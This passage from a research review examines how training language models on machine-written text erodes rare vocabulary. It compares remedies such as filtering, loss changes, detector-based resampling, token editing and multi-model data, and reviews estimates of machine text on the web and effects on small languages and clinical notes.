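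More generally, let $k$ be the share of all passages that a filter keeps, and $k_{\text{word}}$ the share it keeps of passages containing a certain word. The word's frequency then changes from $p$ to about

$$p'=p\,\frac{k_{\text{word}}}{k}.$$

In the example, the ratio is 0.37/0.5, or 0.74. If every generation used the same filter, the word would fall to about 5% of its original frequency in ten generations, even without random loss. If $p$ is zero, $p'$ is also zero, so no filter can restore a word that the generated text lacks.

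Le tested filtering by probability with OPT-125m. In each generation, the model wrote 8,000 passages and the next model trained on the 4,000 most probable ones. After ten generations, rare-word coverage relative to generation 0 was 5%. Keeping 4,000 passages at random instead left 57%, about the same as using no filter. Selecting the most probable passages also left 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words of output, compared with 940 for random selection.

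The trigram models generated 60,000 tokens per generation and kept about half. These are the results after twelve generations:

| Sentences kept | Rare-word coverage, Darwin | Rare-word coverage, Melville | Rise in perplexity, Darwin | Rise in perplexity, Melville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 20% | 18% | 7.7-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Random half | 20% | 18% | 7.7-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Most probable under the model itself | 24% | 21% | 7.9-fold | 4.6-fold |
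| Most probable under a reference model | 2% | 1% | 11.2-fold | 4.9-fold |
| Closest match to human word sequences | 3% | 2% | 107.5-fold | 34.7-fold |
| Those favouring rare words | 56% | 44% | 12.3-fold | 7.3-fold |

Filtering by the trigram model's own likelihood did not reduce coverage. Le suggests that this is because transformers rank whole lines more sharply than trigram models do. The way a trigram model handles rare words may also contribute. If a word occurs once in the corpus, the model has seen only one continuation and gives that continuation a probability of at least 90%. The words after a rare word therefore have very low losses, which can offset the high loss of the rare word itself.

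The reference model was trained on a separate fifth of the book, so this filter used human text from outside the lineage. It still removed nearly all the rare words, probably because many did not occur in that fifth. Human text helps little if a filter uses it only to rank machine-written sentences by how ordinary they are. Le compares such filters to conformist learners, people who copy whatever is most common.

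A single round of filtering does less damage, but it doesn't repair machine-written text either. Zhu and colleagues applied four filters to the Cosmopedia collection before training OLMo-237M. One of them estimated how common each passage's words and two-word sequences were in human and machine text, then favoured passages that looked more human. Perplexity on Wikitext-103 rose from 1,606 without filtering to 1,757 with this filter. The best of the four, based on perplexity, reached 1,193 when it selected from the larger pool, while human text gave 187. These figures measure only prediction, and the gap between human and machine text also reflects the different subject matter of the two collections.

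### Why favouring rare words also keeps errors

On Darwin, favouring rare words raised coverage from 20% to 56%, but perplexity grew 12.3-fold instead of 7.7-fold. Le's explanation is that the filter kept the rare words by keeping the errors around them, since errors are rare too. A whole-word trigram model cannot misspell anything, but it can make errors by putting unusual words in an order that no person would use.

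A lineage with 10% fresh text had slightly lower coverage (49%), but its perplexity rose only 2.8-fold. Fresh text contains rare words in sentences people wrote, so the next model also learns how to use them.

The problem may be worse for models that build words from pieces, because a filter that favours rare strings would also favour the models' misspellings. Zhu and colleagues make a similar objection to generating huge amounts of text and keeping only the unusual parts. These contain both noise and useful information, and separating the two may require extensive human annotation.

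### Ignoring confident predictions during training

Studies of the remaining remedies reported perplexity, task scores or general variety but not rare-word coverage, so the effect on rare words is mostly inferred from how each method works.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, changed the training loss. They found that a fine-tuned model gives much higher probabilities to tokens in its own text than to tokens in unseen text. They therefore treat high confidence as a sign of machine writing and ignore any token whose probability exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

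$$L(p)=\begin{cases}-\ln p & \text{if } p\le\gamma,\\ 0 & \text{if } p>\gamma.\end{cases}$$

Their main experiments used a threshold of 0.9. If one word follows a given context 95% of the time, ordinary training moves the model's probability for that word towards 95%. Under the new loss, occurrences of the word stop counting once its probability passes 90%, while the other 5% of cases still push it down. The probability settles near 90%, which leaves the alternatives with about twice their true share.

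Rare words often occur where the next word is much less certain. After "the boat was lost in the", the most likely word in the earlier example, "storm", had a probability of only 50%. The new loss is identical to the ordinary one there, so it doesn't directly help "maelstrom". Focal loss, an older alternative, multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^2$ at the setting the researchers used. That cuts the weight of "storm" to 25% but leaves "maelstrom", at a probability of 2%, with 96%. In principle, focal loss should therefore help rare words more than the new loss does when the next word is uncertain.

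The experiments had six stages. At each one, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text and the researchers added a block of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. They tested factual memory by checking whether a model gave a true sentence a higher probability than a false one, with 50% as chance. For Llama-3.2-1B on Wikipedia text, accuracy on the first block, which every later model had rewritten, fell as follows:

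| Training loss | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3% | 64.3% |
| Ignoring tokens above 0.9 | 81.5% | 68.2% |
| Focal loss | 82.7% | 68.1% |

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues define failure as accuracy below 75%. In their results, they report that the new loss delays failure by a factor of 2.3, but in their conclusion they give 1.7. Interpolating between their scores for each stage gives 1.7 for both the new loss and focal loss.

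They also compared token frequencies in the generated and original text, which diverged more slowly under the new loss. This was their closest measure of vocabulary, but it counts subword tokens rather than words and combines them into one number, so it can't show how many rare words survived. The loss only reweights text the model already has. New words in these experiments came from the block of human text added at each stage.

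### Detecting machine text and resampling the corpus

Drayson and colleagues tried to recover the human part of a corpus when nobody knows which documents are machine-written. Their method has three steps:

1. A detector estimates the probability $q_i$ that document $i$ is machine-written.
2. Each document gets a weight proportional to $(1-q_i)^b$, where $b$ corrects the detector's tendency to label text as machine-written.
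3. The researchers draw a new corpus with these weights, 1.5 times as large as the old one, allowing repeats but at most ten copies of any document.

Their formula and threshold give $b\approx7.5$, so a document with $q=0.1$ gets about 84 times the weight of one with $q=0.5$.

They tested the method over nine generations of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with human text always in the pool. When the pool was half human and GPT-2 generated text from its unaltered probabilities, resampling lowered its final perplexity by 26% compared with training on the whole pool. In the other three combinations of model and sampling method, the reduction was between 1.5% and 4.5%. The resampled corpus also gave better results than using a perfect detector to remove all the machine text. Repetition may explain some of that advantage. If resampling picked only human documents, it would use each one three times on average,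 whereas removing the machine text would leave one copy of each.

Resampling can both protect and remove rare words. Le points out that a detector penalises features that models over-use, which is roughly the opposite of what a likelihood filter does. But drawing at random also leaves out some documents, along with any words found only in them. Even if all the human documents had equal weight and averaged three copies, about 5% would be missing. With unequal weights, a human document with a doubtful detector score could easily disappear. If documents with $q=0.1$ averaged three copies, one with $q=0.5$ would have a 96% chance of being left out.

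The researchers measured perplexity, accuracy, readability, similarity to human text, and repetition within and between documents. None of these measures shows which words remained. The detector adds outside information because it was trained on labelled human and machine text, but it can only find words already in the pool. Its accuracy was 95% on familiar kinds of text and 86% on GPT-4 and human text from four unfamiliar domains.

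### Editing only the predictable tokens in human text

Zhu and colleagues propose ToEdit, a method that starts with human text and leaves most of it unchanged. In one pass over the text, Llama-3-8B calculates the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The software then replaces only the tokens with a probability of at least 0.99, drawing each replacement from the model's eight most probable tokens.

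This method should preserve nearly all rare words, because they seldom have a probability of 0.99 or higher. The exceptions are mostly names that recur within a document and the later pieces of a word, such as "strom" after "mael". Even these should rarely change, since a token above the 0.99 threshold has at least a 99% chance of being drawn again. In one instruction dataset, 12.5% of the tokens were above the threshold, so the method as described would change at most about one token in 800.

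The published results suggest larger edits than this. After one round, the number of tokens above the threshold fell by 34,584, although the calculation allows for only about 5,800 replacements. Some of the fall could come from replacements that make later tokens less predictable. But one published example turns "analyze the individual, non-repeated words elements present" into "quantify unique words", and replacing tokens one for one should not shorten a phrase that much.

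Zhu and colleagues found that OLMo-1B's average task score was 38.83 after further training on the original biomedical text and 40.89 after further training on the edited text. The gain may be within the variation between runs, because a separate biomedical comparison of thresholds gave only 38.69 at 0.99. In that comparison, replacing tokens with a probability of 0.1 or less, where most rare words would be, lowered the score to 35.72. For a model trained from scratch, editing raised the average from 32.75 to 33.11.

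They also proved that when a linear model repeatedly edits its own training data, its error is at most twice that of the first generation, however many rounds there are. If the data is completely replaced each round, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof assumes that each data point changes in at most one round. In the instruction dataset, the share of tokens above the threshold fell only from 12.5% to 11.1% over two rounds, so many tokens would probably qualify for editing more than once.

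ToEdit keeps the rare words that people wrote in the original corpus, but it doesn't produce additional text, so it can't help a developer who has run out of human writing.

### Drawing text from several models

Zamaraeva and colleagues found with news text that models differ in some of the words they leave out, so text from several models can cover more of the human vocabulary than text from one. Suppose people would use a word ten times in a corpus, and that one of four models uses it as often as people do while the other three never use it. If each model writes a quarter of the corpus, the word's expected count is 2.5 and it has an 8% chance of being absent. If one of the other three models writes the whole corpus, the word will be absent.

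In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned two Llama models on answers from either one model or four models of similar size. They then measured average perplexity on answers by people:

| Source of the training answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| One small model | 11.04 | 6.88 |
| Four small models | 6.88 | 5.11 |
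| One medium model | – | 5.86 |
| Four medium models | – | 4.42 |
| One large model | – | 5.71 |
| Four large models | – | 4.86 |
| People | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Four sources were better than one in every comparison, and human answers were better than either. But the single source was always a Llama model, and Llama-3.1-8B was trained on its own answers. The benefit may come from learning from unfamiliar models rather than from having four sources. Training on answers from a single model of another family would help distinguish these explanations.

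The effect on variety was less consistent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.08 for word variety within answers after training on one source and 75.49 after training on four. Its score for variety between answers was slightly lower with four sources (52.99) than with one (53.74). Schaffelder and Gatt did not measure the fine-tuned models' rare-word coverage. They also removed the highest perplexities before averaging, which may have excluded some of the answers with the rarest words.

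Other models add words from outside a given lineage, but they cannot supply words that none of them use. Such gaps are more likely when the models have similar tendencies in word choice. In this experiment, every model generated text with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, so the same kind of filter removed improbable words from all the training answers.

### Starting from human word lists

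A developer can also put rare words directly into the prompt. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) did this for six Southeast Asian languages, some of which have very little training text. Dictionaries and word lists exist for about 70% of the world's languages, while Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, have text in only about 4%.

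For each new text, the software gives the model a prompt with 300 dictionary words, and the model uses whichever ones fit. The software draws 30 of the words from roughly the 500 most frequent entries and the other 270 from less frequent entries related to a random topic. Within each group, more frequent words are more likely to be drawn. The prompt also includes three examples by a native speaker.

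Sinanta and colleagues tested three commercial models. In each cell below, the first figure is for prompts with only the human examples, and the second is for prompts that also included the word list. Variety is the share of sequences of one to five words that were distinct and contained only dictionary words. Native speakers rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Language | Words not in the dictionary | Variety in paragraphs | Fluency of paragraphs |
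|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 1.8% → 1.4% | 0.548 → 0.721 | 4.99 → 4.81 |
| Vietnamese | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.448 → 0.712 | 4.52 → 3.54 |
| Javanese | 20.0% → 9.0% | 0.244 → 0.470 | 4.23 → 3.81 |
| Minangkabau | 22.1% → 6.4% | 0.256 → 0.518 | 3.58 → 3.92 |

The word lists made the text more varied in all four languages but less fluent in three of them. Sinanta and colleagues report particularly strong fluency results for Acehnese and Hitu, the two languages with the least text. The first two measures favour the method by design, because they count words from the same dictionary that supplied the prompts.

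Measuring rare-word coverage would require counting how much of the dictionary the models eventually used, which neither measure does. A 15-word sentence can use at most 5% of the 300 words on offer. If every word had a 5% chance of being used each time it was offered, the software would have to offer a word about 60 times to give it a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Rare words come up less often, and the model may also skip the ones it has learned least well.

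Many of these languages have no reliable word counts, so each word gets the frequency of its English equivalent in Google Books. The software never offers a word whose equivalent has no count there. That could exclude words for local foods, plants or customs, some of which may be common in the language itself.

Word lists add vocabulary that the model might not write on its own, but the model still determines how most of those words are used. The source of the list also matters. Yang and Nicolai had ChatGPT supply the nouns and verbs for its own prompts, so their list could contain only words that ChatGPT could already produce.

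## What this means for the corpora that models are trained on today

In most of the experiments above, researchers set the share of machine-written text, but a developer who trains on web text has to estimate it. Recent studies suggest that between a third and a half of new English web pages are machine-written. A large training corpus also contains years of older text, so its machine-written share is much lower, and few ordinary words are at risk. The risk is greater for languages with little text and for specialist fields, where corpora are small enough to lose vocabulary quickly.

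### How much web text is machine-written

Researchers use AI detectors, programs that classify a text by its word choice and other statistical patterns, to estimate the share of web text that is machine-generated. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the first saved versions of English pages in the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles with known publication dates. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 490,000 English pages sampled from Common Crawl snapshots, which mix old and new pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl in all languages.

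| Researchers | Pages | Date | Machine-written or machine-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived, English | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, English | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated after ChatGPT's release, English | July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Whole snapshot, English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Whole snapshot, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
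| Visokay and colleagues | Whole snapshot, all languages | August 2026 | About 24% |

Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Yet Visokay and colleagues estimate that the machine-written share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. A steady share among new pages can still raise the share among all pages, but the rise should slow over time. The acceleration therefore suggests that machine writing is spreading beyond articles, that owners are rewriting old pages, or that people are publishing faster.

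### How reliable the estimates are

Detectors work well on unedited English text from a model. Graphite's three detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT, and each missed fewer than 2% of 6,000 articles that recent models wrote for the test. Graphite did not test machine-written drafts that people had edited. The detector that Dolezal and colleagues chose made no errors on texts longer than 50 words, although their length test used only 20 machine-written and 20 human texts for each length.

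Ordinary web pages are harder. Visokay and colleagues ran a detector called Open Pangram on pages from before 2022, when almost no web text was machine-written. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, apparently because it reacted to site templates. They therefore corrected their estimates for errors. In the simplest version of such a correction, with one detector, the true share is

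$$\theta=\frac{F-e}{d-e},$$

where $F$ is the share of pages that the detector flags, $e$ the share of human pages that it flags wrongly and $d$ the share of machine-written pages that it catches. If it catches 72.5% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones, 26.8% of pages flagged means that 32.8% are machine-written.

In languages other than English, Open Pangram detected only 36% of machine-written texts, so the correction almost triples the excess of flagged pages. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test sets included. The uncertainty in the 17.0% estimate for non-English pages is therefore wider than the published range of 15.4% to 18.4%.

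The two English estimates for whole snapshots, 10% from Bestvater and colleagues and 32.8% from Visokay and colleagues, both rely on Open Pangram and date from nearly the same month, although Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector for English pages. Part of the gap comes from page length. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which make up much of the 42% of captures they left out, while Bestvater and colleagues report no such limit. If all the pages flagged in the 10% estimate were longer ones, they would make up about 17% of the longer pages. Correcting for missed machine text would raise this to about 23%.

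A stricter threshold probably explains some of the rest. Pew Research Center reports in the methodology published with the essay that its version flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. A detector with fewer false alarms usually misses more machine text, so the 10% figure is probably too low. The 35% figure for recent pages has a different weakness, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages are not a random sample.

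### From web pages to a training corpus

Training corpora draw on many years of the web. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, examined three widely used ones: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024) and DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022). The growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply machine-written shares of roughly 4%, 9% and 15% in the snapshots of 2023, 2024 and 2025. If everything before 2023 was human-written, a corpus that took equal amounts of text from every year between 2013 and 2025 would be only about 2% machine-written.

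That figure uses the share of pages as the share of text, but a flagged page can contain a lot of human writing. Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model. It flagged 94% of them, although people had written 23% of the tokens in the median text.

Quality filters don't keep machine text out. In FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, both filtered corpora, Thomas and colleagues found that a detector's estimate of machine writing was flat until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The frequency of phrases such as "rich tapestry" followed the same pattern.

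A developer could avoid nearly all machine text by using only pages from before 2023, but the model would then know less about current language. Thomas and colleagues trained separate models on text from single years. The models predicted text from distant years worse than text from nearby ones, and performance dropped more when models trained on earlier text predicted later text than the reverse. DCLM-Baseline showed the same pattern, so machine writing cannot be the only cause.

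Developers also add machine-generated text on purpose, and estimates of machine text on the web don't count it. Nemotron-CC has synthetic and translated parts that Thomas and colleagues left out of their analysis. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a machine-translated training set of a trillion tokens in 36 languages. The size of such a dataset is not enough to calculate the machine-written share of any model's training data, because each developer decides how much of the dataset to use and how often to repeat it.

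Developers can easily add more machine-written text to a corpus on purpose than it picks up from the web. Kang and colleagues got their best results when about 30% of the training data was text rephrased in the style of Wikipedia. If the other 70% came from the web corpus in the example above, about 31% of the combined data would be machine-written, compared with 2% of the web corpus alone. Rephrased or translated pages would probably keep more rare words than text that a model wrote from a short prompt.

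### How these conditions differ from the laboratory lineages

In the experiments where models lost the most words, each model learned only from its predecessor's output, usually a few million tokens or fewer. Web corpora are up to millions of times larger, keep old human text and contain the output of many models. The experiments on accumulation showed that keeping old text slows the loss. Including the output of many models should also help, because different models leave out partly different words.

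However, models that read one another's text can become more alike. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave three models from American, Chinese and French companies a shared pool of 20 human posts about cryptocurrency. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote one sentence on the future of Bitcoin and added it to the pool. By the end, 90% of the posts were machine-written, and a measure of the difference in meaning between the models' answers had fallen from over 20 to about 5. The models were never retrained and answered only one question, so the experiment shows that reading shared text can make models' answers more similar in meaning, but not that it shrinks their vocabulary.

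Measurements of the web itself are also indirect. Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written pages were more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages, with average similarity scores of 0.070 versus 0.053. They found no significant decline in variety of style as machine writing spread. But they measured style by how many three-letter sequences two pages share, and a page could lose many rare words without much change in that measure.

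Visokay and colleagues estimate that machine writing appears on 27.5% of pages from the least connected websites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, but on 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. The less connected sites probably contain many of the web's local names and trade terms. A business owner who asks a model to write a page will still supply the names of the business and the town, so those names may survive better than the rest of the owner's vocabulary.

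Developers can try to filter out machine text before training. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) score a corpus by its variety of words, how quickly the frequency of its word sequences falls from common to rare, and how much its predictability varies between three small models. They compare these scores with those of human text from before chatbots and remove the parts that differ most. When they fine-tuned a model on contaminated text, they found no loss of accuracy from the contamination, but they found that removing more text than was machine-written risked doing harm. Legal and clinical writing is naturally repetitive, so a poorly calibrated filter could remove it, along with the many rare terms it contains.

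### Which words are safe in a very large corpus

The chance that a word is absent depends mainly on how often the human part of the corpus is expected to contain it. Suppose half of a corpus is machine-written and the models never use a certain word. The chance that the whole corpus lacks it is then:

| Frequency in human text | 10 trillion tokens | 1 billion tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
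| 1 in 10 million | Almost zero | Almost zero | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 million | Almost zero | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1 in 1 billion | Almost zero | 61% | 95% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.7% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In the largest corpus, a word that people use once in a billion tokens would still be expected to appear 5,000 times in the half written by people. At that scale, almost no word in a general dictionary would disappear, even if models never wrote it.

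Names, technical terms and dialect forms are easier to lose than other words with the same counts because they cluster in a few sources. A village's name might occur 50 times in a corpus but only on one local website, so a filter that rejects the site removes all 50 occurrences. A filter that favors standard prose is also more likely to remove dialect spellings. Rare phrases are the easiest to lose, since a sequence of five or six ordinary words may occur only once even in trillions of tokens.

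A model may also learn a word poorly even when the word appears in its training corpus. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare, specialist and cultural knowledge, even as larger models have improved on average. The paper reviews knowledge rather than word use, but the two overlap, because a model that knows little about a subject is unlikely to use its terms correctly.

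The table's smaller columns are more relevant to the later stages of training, when developers use much less text to turn a base model into an assistant. Dolezal and colleagues expect machine text on the web to have little effect on these stages, because developers mostly use newly generated data for them anyway. That is hardly reassuring for vocabulary, because it means much of the text that shapes a model's final habits is already machine-written.

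### Languages with little text

Machine translation had filled much of the web in some small languages before chatbots existed. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) checked the Yiddish part of mC4, a multilingual web corpus from 2021. Only 42.2% of its pages were genuine Yiddish from known sources. At least 29.8% were machine translations, which the researchers identified partly by web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of the same site. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew. Machine translations made up 41% of the pages that were either genuine Yiddish or machine-translated.

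The Yiddish part has about 300 million words, of which around 127 million are genuine Yiddish if pages are of similar length. Under the absence formula, a word that Yiddish writers use once in 100 million words then has a 28% chance of being absent, compared with 5% if all the text were genuine.

Katz and colleagues responded by building a new corpus of 915 million words, mostly from books that the Yiddish Book Center had digitised. The same word has only about a 0.01% chance of being absent from a corpus of that size. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B further on this text, with some English added. The new model wrote more natural Yiddish than general models, whose Yiddish tends to sound like German. The German influence may come from machine-translated pages, the much larger amount of German in the general models' training, or both.

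Languages with many grammatical endings have a further problem, because each form of a word is rarer than the word as a whole. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2026) recalls that in earlier translation experiments the French plural "présidentes", for female presidents, disappeared while the masculine "président" became too common. No synonym can replace such a form, because French grammar requires it. Vanmassenhove argues that minority languages and those with many word forms are likely to suffer most as model output returns to training data, though this is a prediction from earlier studies, made in a position paper.

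A language can also gain words that don't reflect ordinary use. Vanmassenhove cites a 2025 study in which models writing Irish adapted English words to Irish spelling. Irish speakers often do this too, so counting such words would not distinguish machine writing from human writing.

Machine translation can still help a developer who has little native text. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, translated English text into Indonesian and Tamil and trained GPT-2 models on the result. After further training on 2.5 billion tokens of native text, the Tamil models predicted native Tamil better than a model trained on 5 billion native tokens alone. Recognising toxic language, which depends more on slang and culture, needed more native text. Velasco and Roque measured average prediction, so the models could have improved overall while remaining weak on rare words.

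The variety of the source text also mattered. Velasco and Roque had a model simplify the English before translation, which reduced the number of distinct English words by 25%, from 12.70 million to 9.56 million. The simplified text was 7% shorter, but by Heaps' law that would reduce distinct words by only about 5%. Models trained on translations of the simplified text predicted native text worse than models trained on translations of the original.

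Filtering out machine translations is harder in small languages. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) found that translation quality varies so much that detectors trained on one subject or translation system often fail on others. Newer models may produce better text. TechRadar's *'A transformative moment'* describes a study by the language-services company RWS in which Google's Gemini Pro scored above 4.5 out of 5 for quality in Kinyarwanda, though a high score does not rule out a narrow vocabulary.

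### Clinical text

Medical records use a specialised vocabulary, and collections of them are small and private. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training clinical models on notes generated by earlier models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on real notes, used it to generate new ones, then trained a fresh copy only on those, repeating the process for four generations of synthetic text.

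The results for a set of 790 clinical notes follow, with lengths calculated from the type-token ratios that He and colleagues report.

| Text | Approximate length in words | Distinct words | Distinct medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 447,000 | 18,970 | 656 |
| First synthetic generation | 260,000 | 18,258 | 464 |
| Second | 274,000 | 10,988 | 379 |
| Third | 287,000 | 7,494 | 303 |
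| Fourth | 288,000 | 5,850 | 222 |

Part of the first drop in medical terms may have occurred because the synthetic text was shorter. Shorter text can't explain the later decline, because length rose slightly while distinct words fell by 68% and medical terms by 52%. Even if every word had started with a single occurrence, drift alone would have removed at most 63% of words in three generations, less than the observed 68%, so the models must also have been under-using words.

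Radiology reports fared worse, with their vocabulary falling from 12,078 distinct words to about 200 and 95% of the final reports following a narrow template. He et al. report the fall as 98.9%, although their counts imply 98.3%. In their sample, the familiar terms "mass", "nodule" and "fracture" no longer appeared as findings.

A third test shows why the number of distinct words can mislead. He and his colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a much larger model, on 1,000 notes from an eye clinic. The number of distinct words more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456, but the terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. The added words were mostly irrelevant to eye medicine.

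Hospital archives still contain years of notes by doctors and nurses, and staff can correct what a model drafts. In their experiment, He and colleagues removed all human text after the first round, so it is a stress test rather than a forecast. They also found that mixing in real notes and filtering for quality preserved variety, while generating more synthetic text did not. But the concern is practical, because 31.5% of US hospitals had already put generative AI into their clinical work, and a hospital cannot replace lost clinical language with text from the open web.

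### Do people adopt the words that models favour?

Fresh human text protects rare words only if people keep using them. A word expected to appear three times in a generation's fresh text has a 5% chance of not appearing at all. If people began to write like models and used the word 20% less, that chance would rise to 9%.

Words that models favour have become more common online. Bestvater and colleagues counted a group of them, including "delve", "tapestry" and "crucial", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to close to 26 by early 2024, and was 26 in the first half of 2026.

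These pages include both human and machine writing, so machine text could account for the whole rise, which therefore does not show that people changed their habits. If human pages had stayed at 12 per 10,000 words and 35% of pages were machine-written, the machine-written pages would need a rate of about 52 to produce the rise, a little over four times the human rate. Juzek and Ward found far larger differences for some individual words, though the group here also includes common words such as "key" and "significant".

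Scientific abstracts have the same limitation. Vanmassenhove cites a 2024 study that found sharp increases in the use of "delve", "crucial" and "significant" in medical abstracts after chatbots became available. Some authors may have picked up these words from reading machine text, but others probably had a model write or edit the abstract. Vanmassenhove considers the long-term effect on human language unsettled. Unscripted speech would be a better test because people can't paste in a model's sentences when they talk.

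If people do adopt these habits, machine text will also become harder to measure. Visokay and colleagues estimate how often their detector mistakes human writing for machine text, mainly using pages written before 2022. Writing by people who now write more like a model could trigger the detector more often than those pages do, and the correction would then count some of it as machine text.
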